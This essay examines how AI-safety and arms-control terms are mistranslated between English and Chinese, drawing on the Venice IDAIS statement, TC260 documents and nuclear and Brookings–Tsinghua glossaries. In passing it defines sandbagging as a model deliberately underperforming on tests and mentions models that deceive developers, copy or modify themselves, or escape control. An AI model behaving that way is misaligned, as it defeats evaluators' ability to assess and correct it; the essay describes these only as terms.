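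Outside translators disagree about the title of another TC260 document, which sets out how companies should test generative AI. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) called it "Basic Safety Requirements", which differs from the committee's own English title. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, called it "Security Requirements". In the passages they quote, companies must watch for content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image, and be careful with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The Chinese word 安全 covers all of these risks, which explains the disagreement. American readers may be surprised by the political rules if they know the document as "Safety Requirements", or may never learn that it mentions self-copying models if they know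 it as "Security Requirements".

That political half is also a reason not to blame every disagreement on translation. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Two delegations can agree on how to translate "safety" and still disagree about whether it includes political censorship.

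Some Chinese institutions now use both "safety" and "security" in English. Chinese companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. The July 2025 revision has the English title "China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework", as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports, while the Chinese title still uses 安全 only once. This is clear on paper, but an interpreter in a meeting who hears only the Chinese title has to know the official English one to translate it correctly.

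### How policy translations can mislead

In July 2024, the Communist Party's Third Plenum, which set economic and social policy for the following years, called for 建立人工智能安全监管制度 (*jianli rengong zhineng anquan jianguan zhidu*). The Party's own English version was "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translated it more directly as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." The word 监管 joins "supervise" and "manage" and is the normal term for what a regulator does. A foreign reader of the official version could easily imagine something looser, such as an advisory board.

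Both translations use "safety", and Sheehan explained why that is probably right. The clause is in a part of the document about public safety, after food and drug safety and disaster relief, and the leaders dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. But that part belongs to a section on national security, and the clause directly before this one is about cybersecurity. Sheehan had time to weigh all this, but when a Chinese participant quotes the clause in a discussion, the interpreter hears only six words without the surrounding text.

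An older phrase could mislead foreign readers more seriously. For years Chinese leaders have said that AI must be 安全、可靠、可控 (*anquan, kekao, kekong*), "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan judged from the context that they mainly meant national security and China's own control over the technology, but a Western AI scientist who reads "safe and controllable" will think of keeping powerful systems under human control. Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes also require "safety/security evaluations". Their purpose was to stop the spread of politically sensitive content and of material that infringed citizens' rights, whereas AI safety researchers would expect them to look for dangerous capabilities.

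Readers can also overlook a safety concern. In 2021 Gao Wen, who directs a major Chinese AI laboratory and has briefed the Party's top leaders, co-wrote a paper warning that an AI able to improve itself would by default bring catastrophe. Its English title refers to the "Security Risks" of artificial general intelligence, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a review of Chinese institutions that do similar work to the American and British AI safety institutes. Someone searching for Chinese work on AI safety could mistake it for a paper about hacking.

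These examples show how misunderstandings can arise, but not how often foreign readers have misunderstood the terms. They also come from written policy, where readers can check the original Chinese, which people who hear the same words in a meeting usually can't do.

### Several Chinese words for one English word

In AI, an agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching the web, running code or sending messages. The Chinese word 智能体, "intelligent body", suggests a machine that acts by itself. The alternative, 代理, also means a sales representative or a proxy, and suggests someone who acts for a client. Suppose an American warns that "an agent may exceed its authority." If the interpreter says 智能体, Chinese listeners will think of a machine that has escaped its limits and will probably want to discuss technical controls. If the interpreter says 代理, a lawyer among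 them may think of the familiar problem of a representative who does more than the client allowed, and want to discuss who pays for the damage.

Simultaneous interpreters take turns, so one may translate "agent" as 智能体 and the next as 代理. Listeners may then think that the speaker has moved on to a different kind of system. In a dialogue on AI and biological weapons, the interpreters need a third word, because a biological agent is 生物剂 (*shengwuji*, "biological preparation"). An American who asks "whether these agents are dangerous" should specify AI agents or biological agents.

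The variety of terms causes trouble in English too. Wasil and Durgin quote the Chinese cybersecurity scholar Fang Binxing on "AI Actants" that might harm people to defend their own survival. American participants might not realize that he meant something close to what they call agents.

"Evaluation" has even more Chinese translations. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* used five search terms for testing, evaluation or assessment: 评测 (*pingce*), 评估 (*pinggu*), 测试 (*ceshi*), 检测 (*jiance*) and 检验 (*jianyan*). They overlap but aren't interchangeable. 测试 means trying something out, 评估 means forming a judgment about it, and 检验 is used for inspecting goods against a standard. If an American proposes "joint evaluations" to learn what a model can do, an interpreter who chooses 检验 makes the proposal sound like an inspection that a Chinese company could fail.

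"Interpretability" and "explainability" are hard to translate in both directions. Many English-speaking researchers use "interpretability" for the study of what happens inside a model, and "explainability" for giving users an understandable reason for a result. Chinese speakers commonly use 可解释性 (*kejieshixing*, "ability to be explained") for both. Those who want to distinguish the two may use another word, such as 可理解性 (*kelijiexing*, "ability to be understood"), for one of them, but they don't all make the same choice. An interpreter working into Chinese may therefore have to choose between several words, and one working into English has to guess which meaning the speaker intended. Concordia AI used both English words in its account of a 2025 conference in Shanghai, "interpretability" for research that an official action plan proposed funding and "explainability" for what a Chinese scientist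 feared hasty deployment would weaken.

Suppose an American asks whether Chinese regulators require interpretability. A Chinese official hears 可解释性 and answers yes, thinking of a rule that a company must tell users why an app recommended a video. The American goes home believing that China makes its companies study the inner workings of their models, although neither of them said anything false. The American could have avoided the mistake by asking what a company has to do to satisfy the rule.

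Names of organizations also vary. In two announcements from the same Tsinghua institute, the Safe AI Forum, which hosts the International Dialogues, appeared as AI安全国际论坛 (*AI anquan guoji luntan*, "international forum on AI safety") in 2024 and as 安全人工智能论坛 (*anquan rengong zhineng luntan*, "safe AI forum") in 2026. A Chinese participant could reasonably take these for two organizations.

### Terms that depend on who is listening

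The Chinese term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) literally means "general-use artificial intelligence". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes that it can mean either general-purpose AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). General-purpose AI includes the chatbots that people already use for many tasks. AGI often implies a far more advanced system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

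If a Chinese official says that the country will speed up the development of 通用人工智能, the interpreter could translate the term as "AGI" or "general-purpose AI". Americans who hear "AGI" will think China has joined a race to build machines as capable as people, while those who hear "general-purpose AI" will think of an industrial policy for better chatbots and office software. The official may not have thought about the difference. A cautious interpreter can say "general AI", which is also vague in English and prompts listeners who care about the distinction to ask.

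The rest of the passage often makes the meaning clear. A scientist who uses the term while warning that a system might improve itself beyond human abilities means AGI. When a commentary in the Party newspaper *People's Daily* called for safety research on 通用 models already in development, Sheehan translated the word as "general-purpose". But he had the full commentary in front of him, while a simultaneous interpreter often has to say the English term before the speaker reaches the part that explains it.

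Alignment has a settled Chinese translation, but it can still be misunderstood. Murphy's *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary* translates AI对齐 (*AI duiqi*) only as "AI alignment". The scientists who met in Shanghai in 2025 used 对齐 in the Chinese title of their statement, which appears in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. AI researchers know that alignment means getting a system to follow human intentions and values. To other Chinese listeners, 对齐 means lining up the edge of a paragraph in a word processor, or making sure that colleagues all have the same plan.

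"Alignment" also has a meaning outside AI in English. When an American diplomat says, "We need more alignment before we go further," he or she probably means alignment between the two governments' positions. An interpreter who has said 对齐 all morning may use it again, and a Chinese scientist will hear a demand for more research on AI models. The longer phrase 价值对齐 (*jiazhi duiqi*, "value alignment") doesn't specify whose values. A Western researcher probably has broad human values in mind, while a Chinese official who deals with content rules may think of the "core socialist values" that those rules protect. The translation is correct in both cases, and only a follow-up question would reveal the difference.

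### Terms without a settled Chinese equivalent

New AI terms usually appear in English first, and interpreters may meet one before Chinese specialists have agreed on a translation. "Sandbagging", for instance, is when a model deliberately performs worse on a test than it could. A word-for-word translation would make Chinese listeners think of flood defenses. The interpreter has three better choices:

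- Coin a term from existing words, such as 故意示弱 (*guyi shiruo*, "deliberately appear weak"). This is short, but some listeners may not connect it with the English term they know.
- Borrow "sandbagging" in English. Researchers who have read the papers will understand, and a retired general probably won't.
- Explain that the model is hiding its ability during a test. Everyone can follow this, but it takes several extra seconds each time.

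Consecutive interpreters usually do best to explain the term once, give the English word, and then use a short Chinese one. Simultaneous interpreters can do the same if they see the term in advance. If it comes up unexpectedly in a fast argument, they may only have time to repeat the English.

A coined translation can accidentally match a term from another field. In April 2026, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai released a report on the relationship between superintelligent AI and humanity. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which co-wrote it, announced it in English as *Fudan Think Tank Report Intelligent-Contract Ethics* (2026) and again as *Fudan Think Tank Report, Smart Contract Ethics* (2026). But "smart contract" already means a program that carries out an agreement automatically on a blockchain, so an interpreter who used the second title would lead many American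 technologists to expect a talk about cryptocurrency. "Intelligent-contract" is safer because it sounds odd enough to make people ask what it means.

The Chinese translation of "token" took longer to settle. AI models break text and other data into small pieces called tokens, and companies charge customers by the number processed. Chinese already had words for other kinds of token, such as 令牌 (*lingpai*, "sign of authority") for tokens that prove a user's identity and 代币 (*daibi*, "substitute money") for cryptocurrency tokens. China's national terminology committee recommended 词元 (*ciyuan*, "word element"). In March 2026 Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, used it at a forum in Beijing, and NetEase's *Token中文名定了:词元* (2026) reported that the Chinese name was official. Draft national standards followed in April, with Chinese and English names and definitions for "token"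 and other data terms, according to China Services Info's *Opinions sought for data terms standards*.

Critics prefer 符元 (*fuyuan*, "symbol element"), because models also process images and sound. The committee's supporters answer that a token began as a basic unit of language. Semafor's *China names AI tokens after the yuan* told English readers that Beijing had named tokens after its currency. The character 元 is used for the yuan, but it is also an ordinary character for a basic element, as in 神经元 (*shenjingyuan*, "nerve element"), the Chinese for "neuron". Semafor's reading had some basis, since Chinese readers also noticed the pun on money and Liu himself called tokens a unit for settling payments. But an American who had seen only that headline might mistake a remark about how a model splits up a sentence for a claim about monetary power.

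An official term makes the interpreter's choice easier, but it doesn't change what people in the room are used to. Engineers who have said "token" in English for years may keep doing so, and an older official may need 词元 explained.

### One statement in two languages

The International Dialogues publish their statements in English and Chinese, so readers can check how each term was translated. The Venice statement of September 2024 is a good test because leading AI scientists from both countries signed it and the translators worked from a finished text. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) has the official Chinese translation and the English original on one page. The institute's founding dean, Zhang Ya-Qin, co-founded the dialogues.

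| English original | Official Chinese | More literal English |
|---|---|---|
| multi-agent interactions | 多智能体交互 (*duo zhinengti jiaohu*) | interactions of multiple intelligent bodies |
| safety case | 论证 (*lunzheng*), 安全案例 (*anquan anli*), 安全报告 (*anquan baogao*) | argument, safety example, safety report |
| AI incidents | 人工智能事故 (*rengong zhineng shigu*) | AI accidents |
| responsible scaling policies | 负责扩大政策 (*fuze kuoda zhengce*) | policies for being in charge of expansion |
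| emergent risks | 潜在风险 (*qianzai fengxian*) | latent risks |
| secure verification methods | 安全验证方法 (*anquan yanzheng fangfa*) | secure verification methods, or methods of verifying safety |

The Chinese translation distorts "safety case" more than any other term. In engineering, a safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The statement defines it as a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists. In Chinese, 案例 means a case as an example, such as a case study or a court case, so 安全案例 sounds like an instance of something being safe. In the Chinese version, developers are also told to submit a safety example *and* quantify it convincingly, which turns the definition into a second task. Because the text translates the term in two other ways elsewhere, a Chinese official could conclude that developers must give the regulator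 an argument, an example and a report.

The timing of the safety case also became less clear. The English summary would require one "prior to deploying" a model whose capabilities pass a threshold. The Chinese summary requires a highly credible argument once a model passes the threshold, but doesn't mention deployment. A later passage partly restores the meaning by saying that governments could require expert approval before further training or deployment. Someone who read only the Chinese summary would not know that the scientists wanted the safety case before deployment.

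The translation of "incident" matters more now that the governments are setting up a channel for AI incidents. The scientists' statement proposes plans for severe AI incidents and a database to track them. Its Chinese version translates "incident" as 事故, which normally means an accident. This is narrower than the English word, which can cover a deliberate attack, even though the statement's opening paragraph warns about malicious use of AI. The official in the earlier example who offered to report 安全事件 used a broader term than 事故.

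"Responsible scaling policies" are AI companies' voluntary rules about which safeguards they must have before building or releasing more powerful models. In Chinese, 负责 before a verb usually means "be in charge of", so the translation 负责扩大政策 sounds like a plan for someone to run an expansion. Adding one character to make 负责任 (*fuzeren*, "responsible") would have helped. The translated name doesn't convey the restraint these policies are meant to impose, though the surrounding sentence does call them voluntary commitments.

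"Emergent" is a technical term for behavior that appears when parts of a system interact but can't be seen in the parts alone. Chinese researchers call this 涌现 (*yongxian*, "surge forth"). The translators instead chose 潜在, which suggests a risk that was there all along. The last row of the table shows the problem with 安全 again. In English, the statement calls for verification methods that are themselves secure, so that inspectors can check a developer's claims without exposing private data. In Chinese, the phrase could just as well mean methods for verifying that AI is safe, especially since most of the statement is about that.

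The most technical-sounding term, "multi-agent", was translated correctly. Most of the trouble came from ordinary-looking words such as "case", "incident" and "responsible", which an interpreter who prepares by memorizing machine learning vocabulary could miss.

None of this shows that the people in Venice misunderstood each other. Andrew Yao, who signed the statement, taught and did research at American universities for 30 years, and the other signatories could check the English. But the scientists intended their statement for policymakers in several countries, and a Chinese official is more likely to read the Chinese version.

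### Do specialists really misunderstand each other?

Specialists might object that the problem is exaggerated. Chinese and American AI researchers read the same English papers, attend the same conferences and often use the English word when Chinese has no good equivalent. Someone who has published on alignment won't think 对齐 means aligning text in a word processor.

Wasil and Durgin found some support for this in public statements by leading experts and policymakers in both countries. They concluded that the two sides seemed to share an understanding of several concrete dangers, such as AI systems that copy themselves or escape human control. Sheehan noted that Chinese safety research also builds on work from Western universities. This is good evidence that the main ideas are understood in both languages. It is weaker evidence that people understand each other in conversation, because Wasil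 and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and people who agree that AI might escape control can still mean different things by "control".

American and Chinese experts misunderstood each other for some time in unofficial talks on autonomous weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined these Track II talks in about 2020. The participants were trying to agree on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for the military use of such weapons. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, Shanahan said it took the Americans a while to realize that their Chinese counterparts defined lethal autonomous weapons differently. Until then, he said, "we were talking past each other." They grasped the differences only when both sides put their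 definitions in print.

Shanahan gave the example of an American who says "system" where a Chinese participant uses a word that translates as "platform". Chinese has a standard word for each, 系统 (*xitong*) and 平台 (*pingtai*), so a dictionary would not reveal the problem. In military English, a platform is usually the ship, vehicle or aircraft that carries a weapon, while a weapon system can also include the sensors and software that guide it. A limit on autonomous platforms would cover a drone that chooses its own targets, but it might not cover a missile that does the same after a pilot launches it from a fighter jet.

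This is the recollection of one American, Shanahan, who did not say how the two definitions of autonomous weapons differed or how long the confusion lasted. But he had no obvious reason to invent the story, since he was defending the talks and it makes them look slow. The story also fits the pattern in the Venice statement, where common words caused more trouble than technical ones.

The objection is therefore strongest for a meeting of AI scientists who discuss experiments, mostly in English. It is weaker when former officials, lawyers and military officers also take part. Even scientists may have to explain their conclusions to such people. After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings of the International Dialogues, participants presented their statements to senior Chinese officials, according to IDAIS.

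Interpreters can prepare for this by asking each speaker a few questions about ordinary words before the session, which takes less effort than studying machine learning for a month. Does "safety" include attacks? Does "incident" include deliberate acts? Does "agent" mean software or a pathogen? If a speaker can't answer, the delegation should settle the question before explaining its position to anyone else.

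## What can a shared glossary do, and what can it not do?

Delegations can settle many of these questions on paper before they meet. A bilingual term list gives interpreters a Chinese equivalent for each English term. Parallel glossaries, in which each side writes its own definitions of the same terms, let each side learn what the other means. If a term list pairs "loss of control" with 失控 (*shikong*), every interpreter who uses it will translate the term correctly. But only the definitions will show that Chinese experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue count some ordinary malfunctions as 失控, while the Americans use "loss of control" only for systems that people can no longer direct or oversee.

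### The nuclear glossary of 2008

A group of American and Chinese scientists had been discussing nuclear arms control since 1988. They had interpreters and bilingual colleagues and had known one another for years, but they still found that they understood some terms differently. They said this was why they wrote the National Academies' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*, a book of about 1,000 terms published in Washington and Beijing in 2008.

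Ming-Shih Lu, who had retired from Brookhaven National Laboratory, chaired the American team of five, which included the physicist Richard Garwin and Alastair Iain Johnston, a China scholar at Harvard. Tian Dongfeng of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons, chaired the Chinese team of ten. The two teams took up the idea of a glossary in April 2006. The Chinese team drew up a first list of terms, and both teams worked on it by email and at joint meetings. Six American and ten Chinese reviewers commented on the draft before the teams settled the text in November 2007. For definitions, the teams preferred international documents, then government ones, then established handbooks and dictionaries.

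Most of the book simply lists terms in both languages, because the teams agreed easily on the translations and saw little risk of confusion. They planned to define only about 100 terms, according to the National Academies' description of the project. Some of these had a single meaning in one language but several possible equivalents in the other, so the teams wrote a common definition and printed it in both. For terms with several meanings even within one language, the teams listed the senses a reader might meet among, for instance, officers and diplomats.

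A careful glossary can still mislead people outside the group that wrote it. The pairing of *weishe* with "deterrence" that Kulacki warned about comes from this book. Even the Chinese title is ambiguous. 核安全 (*he anquan*) can mean nuclear safety or nuclear security, and Chinese cataloguers filed the book under safety technology.

The National Academies say this work led to an official glossary, which the United States, China, France, Russia and Britain presented to the 2015 review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. China led the five-power effort, which some people saw as a distraction, according to The Diplomat. The worry is understandable, because governments could spend years defining words while their arsenals grew.

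Li Bin, the arms control scholar, and Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, both considered the glossary a necessary step. At a discussion at the Carnegie Endowment, Li called the existing nuclear dialogues "difficult and inefficient", partly because Americans and Chinese think about nuclear weapons differently. But he pointed out that the five governments had mostly defined technical terms, on subjects such as nuclear testing and the production of nuclear material, and had left out general terms he thought critical, such as "arms race" and "threat". He said Americans call another country a threat when it has both the ability and the intention to harm them, while Chinese experts speak more broadly of security challenges, which can include corruption at home and American arms sales to Taiwan. The five governments would have found it much harder to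 agree on a definition of "threat" than on one for a type of uranium.

### Defining terms in Hawaii

The organizers of the Hawaii nuclear dialogue had already tried a method that suits such terms better. In June 2011, nine Chinese and more than 20 American participants met in Honolulu to discuss nine terms from both countries' policy documents and analytical writing, expressly without aiming for consensus. *US-China Strategic Dialogue, Phase VI* (Lindsey, Glosny and Twomey, 2011) describes the method. Before the meeting, one American and one Chinese participant each wrote a page or two for each term on what it meant in their own country. Three small groups then took three terms each, heard both definitions and discussed them for an afternoon. The next morning the groups' chairs, one from each side, reported to the full meeting.

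Both sides understood an arms race as a rapid build-up in which two countries react to each other. To the Chinese participants, the term also implied two roughly equal powers choosing to compete for supremacy. The Americans thought countries could get into an arms race just by responding to changes in the balance of power. This explained why the Chinese were reluctant to say that the United States and China were in an arms race, which to them would have meant that the two countries were actively hostile. An American who heard only the refusal might have thought the Chinese were denying their country's military build-up.

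The discussion of "crisis stability" went less smoothly. The Americans treated it as an analytical term about the size and capabilities of each side's forces, and whether either side had a reason to strike first in a crisis. The Chinese thought that any discussion of a crisis had to include politics, and objected to limiting the term to nuclear crises. Some said it could never apply to China, which had pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. Some also feared that the term pushed the two countries into an adversarial relationship. An American replied that planning to put out a house fire doesn't force anyone to set the house on fire. Other Chinese participants were willing to use the term if the Americans explained what they meant each time. Lindsey, Glosny and Twomey concluded that another phrase would probably be better.

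Almost any interpreter would have missed the difference between a third pair of terms. The Americans used "mutual deterrent" and "dual deterrent" as synonyms for two countries that can deter each other. The Chinese participants agreed about "mutual", but by "dual" they meant one country that can deter two others. An interpreter who switched between the terms for style could have changed a statement about two countries into one about three without noticing.

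The organizers changed the method slightly for the next meeting, in June 2012. They chose nine terms, of which three were academic, three came from Chinese military publications and three came from American policy statements (Glosny, Twomey and Jacobs, 2013, *U.S.-China Strategic Dialogue, Phase VII Report*). Each side was to write a page about the terms from its own country, and both were to write about the academic ones.

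One of the Chinese terms was 战争控制 (*zhanzheng kongzhi*), "war control". The Chinese participant who wrote its page preferred 战局控制 (*zhanju kongzhi*), "control of the war situation", and explained that it meant preparing before a war to limit the danger, then keeping the fighting from spreading or escalating. The Chinese participants insisted that this applied only to conventional war, because nobody could control a nuclear one. They said China would answer any nuclear attack, however small, with everything it had left. American strategists do consider limited nuclear strikes, so an American who read "war control" in a Chinese military text could easily have taken it for a plan to fight a nuclear war in stages.

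Chinese participants said that controlling a war meant seizing and keeping the initiative. The Americans linked this to escalation dominance, the ability to prevail at each higher level of violence. This gave them another reason to worry, because an aggressive conventional move meant to contain a war might widen it. The definition clarified what the Chinese participants meant but did not remove this danger.

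The claim that China would launch everything also shows how hard it is to tell a definition from a policy statement. China's no-first-use pledge came up repeatedly in 2012, and Glosny and colleagues thought it hindered concrete discussion of how a crisis might escalate. For example, Chinese participants said that China did not practice "nuclear signaling" because they considered it coercive. After long questioning, one of them acknowledged that raising the alert level might count as a signal, but added that some in China regarded it as a routine improvement in readiness. Definitions written in advance don't stop people from reciting official positions, but they give the other side something specific to ask about.

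The people who organized the exercises also wrote the reports, for the agency that paid for the meetings, so their view that the method worked is not independent. But they also recorded failures, including a Chinese term that nobody had written a page on, and gave one example of a discussion that may have had an effect. It concerned "extended deterrence", the American promise to protect allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. In 2011 Chinese participants told the Americans that, after earlier dialogues and a new US nuclear policy document, their side had met internally to develop a more balanced view of the term. They now said that the promise restrained Japan and South Korea from building their own nuclear weapons, though they still worried about Taiwan.

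The 2011 agenda also bears on the complaint about distraction. Terminology took up roughly half of the working time, but asking for definitions also gave participants a polite way to ask about policy. The group that discussed "arms control negotiations", for example, spent its time on when China might join such negotiations. One Chinese participant said that China didn't need as many nuclear weapons as the United States and Russia, but that those two countries would have to make cuts first.

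### The Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries

The AI experts first planned something closer to a joint manual. The Chinese team complained in Tsinghua CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) that the lack of unified AI terminology hampered international talks. By February 2023, the Chinese experts had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and the two sides had jointly interpreted 25. A year later in Munich, they discussed the first six, which included autonomous weapons systems, lethality, and human-machine interaction.

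The two teams ended up with parallel glossaries. Brookings (2024) published the American one on August 30, and CISS published the Chinese one the same month. Each team wrote its own definitions, largely from its own country's official documents and technical references. Neither had to accept the other's wording, so disagreements could stay visible.

"Autonomous weapons" shows the advantage. The Americans quote a Pentagon directive, under which the term covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A weapon still counts if the operator can override it. In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese team instead quotes China's position at the United Nations, which divides such weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones and would prohibit only the second kind. An unacceptable weapon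 has at least five features:

- It carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes at any point in its mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it is activated.
- It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns in ways that go beyond what people expected.

A drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, though not an unacceptable one under the Chinese definition. If the two governments announced a ban on "unacceptable autonomous weapons", many Americans would assume it covered this drone. The misunderstanding Shanahan described in the earlier talks on such weapons may have been of this kind.

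The two teams also differ on "meaningful human control". The Chinese experts noted that it was not an official military term, and understood it to mean that people confirm critical steps, such as verifying the target and carrying out the strike. The Americans added that operators must be trained and know enough to judge whether the strike is lawful, and that the weapon must be tested. An operator who approves each step with too little information might satisfy the Chinese description but not the American one.

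Sometimes one side has no equivalent concept. For American officers, a "decision point" is a point in time and space at which a commander expects to make a key decision. The Chinese experts offered "decision-making" as the nearest idea and described how a commander receives an order, works out the superior's intentions, assesses the situation and decides. If an American proposes to keep a human at every decision point, a Chinese officer may think the proposal is about the commander's judgment in general.

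Participants in the dialogue value this work highly. Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation, said in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that the lack of shared definitions had limited how precisely the two sides understood each other. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined through the terminology group in September 2023, recalled that everyone agreed on the need to manage AI's risks but repeatedly faced the question of what those risks were.

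Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation funds the dialogue, went much further at the same event. He said the glossary's publication led to the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement came less than three months after the glossary, but Forrest offered no evidence that the two were connected. Kahl claimed only that the dialogue had found common ground on this principle before the presidents endorsed it.

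### How the two sides define AI risk

The teams then turned to risk. At their February 2025 meeting in Munich, both sides proposed 20 risk terms for discussion and each defined nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings added nine American definitions on March 15, 2025, and one more on January 20, 2026. The 2026 definition was presumably for "loss of control", because Tsinghua CISS posted a Chinese report on that term the same day.

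Li Qiang, a professor of military law, wrote that report, Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). He found no established Chinese definition of "loss of control" for AI, so he built one from general Chinese usage, a work on military command, and the AI Safety Governance Framework issued by China's cybersecurity standards committee. The table compares the American definitions with the closest wording in his report. Only "loss of control" has a formal definition in both columns.

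| Term | American definition | Closest Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for reasons that include misalignment, deception, self-improvement and self-replication | A system fails to operate according to the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |
| Controllability | The ability to understand, regulate and manage a system's decision-making and output | Control means being in charge of something and keeping it within bounds, which requires assessing it accurately and correcting it |
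| Catastrophic risk | An event would permanently harm at least 20% of a country's people, or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable, perhaps only for a time | Extremists could use AI to make nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons, and existing controls would fail |
| Existential risk | The same as catastrophic risk, but for the whole world | Loss of control could threaten humanity's survival and development |

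The Chinese definition of loss of control is broader because of the word "or". Suppose an army's AI system sends supply trucks to the wrong depot, and an officer notices and stops it. This fits the first half of the Chinese definition, because the system failed to do what people intended, but it doesn't fit the American one, because the officer could still oversee and direct the system. If both countries promised to report every loss of control through the planned channel for AI incidents, China would have to report the incident and the United States would not.

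For Li Qiang, 失控 (loss of control) also includes losing control over dangerous knowledge. An AI model that helps a terrorist design a chemical weapon may be doing what its user asked. Americans would usually call this misuse, and their definition of loss of control doesn't cover it. A Chinese delegate who proposes talks on 失控 may therefore have terrorists in mind, while the Americans prepare to discuss models that deceive their developers.

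The definitions of controllability are closer, since both require people to assess a system and correct it. But the American definition also requires people to understand how the system makes decisions, a demanding standard for today's large models. The Americans put the ability to switch off a misbehaving system under a separate term, "governability". The Chinese glossary of 2024 calls for weapons that are used "controllably" and allow people to intervene at any time. So a Chinese delegate who asks whether a system is controllable may also be asking whether it can be switched off.

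Legal terms can also cause misunderstanding. Li Qiang, who has a background in law, suggests that two tests from international law could apply to AI by analogy. The "overall control" test requires that a state help organize, coordinate or plan an armed group's military actions, as well as finance, train or equip it. The "effective control" test requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular act. An engineer would probably take "effective control" to mean that the controls work, while a lawyer might be asking whether anyone had ordered the AI system to do what it did.

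The American thresholds for catastrophic and existential risk look precise but produce odd results. An event that permanently harmed 60 million Americans would not meet the 20% threshold for a catastrophe unless it also ruined half the country's infrastructure or livable environment, while in a country of a million people, permanently harming 200,000 would be enough. A cyberattack that disabled half the world's infrastructure for a week would count as existential, even if it killed few people. Many researchers use "existential risk" only for human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could never recover. The Chinese passage about humanity's survival is closer to that ordinary meaning, though it gives no threshold.

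Even a finished bilingual text can contain a mistake that reverses the meaning. The Chinese report warns that extremists may gain knowledge of weapons if people cannot manage the risk effectively. Its English version says this may happen "without insufficient management". Most readers will guess what the translator meant, but an interpreter who copied the phrase into a list of useful expressions would pass on the error.

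The National Academies' arms control committee and the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control, the groups behind the 2008 nuclear book, are now writing an English–Chinese glossary of terms for cybersecurity and cyber operations, which the Academies list as in progress. They plan to consult experts from government, universities and industry and to publish peer-reviewed definitions in both languages. This is closer to the joint approach of 2008 than to the parallel one that Brookings and CISS chose. A joint approach may be harder for cyber operations, because neither government is likely to want its terms to reveal much.

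### Preparing the interpreters

An interpreter can't look up a long definition while someone is speaking, so the organizers have to condense the glossaries to a page or two. The interpreters then have to memorize most of it.

Interpreters start preparing with the papers and slides. They pick out names, abbreviations, figures and recurring phrases, look up translations, and mark anything they can't find or don't understand. Speakers often finish their slides the night before, in which case an earlier talk on the same subject is much better than nothing. If a paper is too sensitive to send, the speaker can still provide a list of terms and numbers.

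The interpreters then need a briefing with a specialist, ideally one from each delegation. Half an hour is enough for the specialists to explain how the main ideas relate and answer the questions the interpreters marked. A diagram of how a company tests a model before releasing it will help more than 20 more vocabulary words, because an interpreter who knows the usual order of events can better anticipate how a sentence will end.

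Finally, both delegations should approve the term list. If only the American organizers check it, Chinese participants may hear translations that none of them would use. All the interpreters should work from the same version, so that their translations match. A useful list has a third column for warnings, which the organizers can take from the parallel glossaries:

| English | Chinese | Warning |
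|---|---|---|
| loss of control | 失控 (*shikong*) | A Chinese speaker may mean an ordinary malfunction |
| existential risk | 生存风险 (*shengcun fengxian*, "survival risk") | An American may include disasters that humanity would survive |
| autonomous weapon | 自主武器 (*zizhu wuqi*) | The American term includes weapons that an operator can override |
| dual deterrent | Ask the speaker | It may involve two countries or three |

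Interpreters shouldn't add these warnings to what a speaker says. If a Chinese official says 失控, the interpreter says "loss of control" and leaves it to the participants to ask what happened. The warning helps the interpreter avoid making the sentence more specific, for example by saying that an AI "escaped", and recognize when to ask the chair for clarification.

It is harder to say how much preparation improves accuracy, because Zhao and Pöchhacker noted that researchers knew little even about the effect of a full script. Preparation should still help with technical speech. An interpreter who has converted the large numbers beforehand can keep listening while saying them. An agreed list should also make terms more consistent, and could have prevented the three translations of "safety case" in the Venice statement. But a list can't help when a speaker drops the prepared talk and starts arguing,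 and an interpreter who relies on it too much may say the expected term instead of the one the speaker used.

### Where glossaries fall short

A shared glossary is hard to keep current because terms age quickly and experts write definitions slowly. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began in October 2019 and published its first glossaries almost five years later. The Americans then added only ten terms in the next 17 months. Their glossary covers drones, robots and neural networks, but has no entry for AI agents or large language models, which many participants in an AI dialogue now want to discuss. The online version of the nuclear glossary was supposed to be updated routinely to avoid this problem, but the National Academies report that follow-up work added a small number of terms. An organizer can keep a short interpreters' list current much more easily by having someone write down every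 term that caused trouble and correcting the list that evening.

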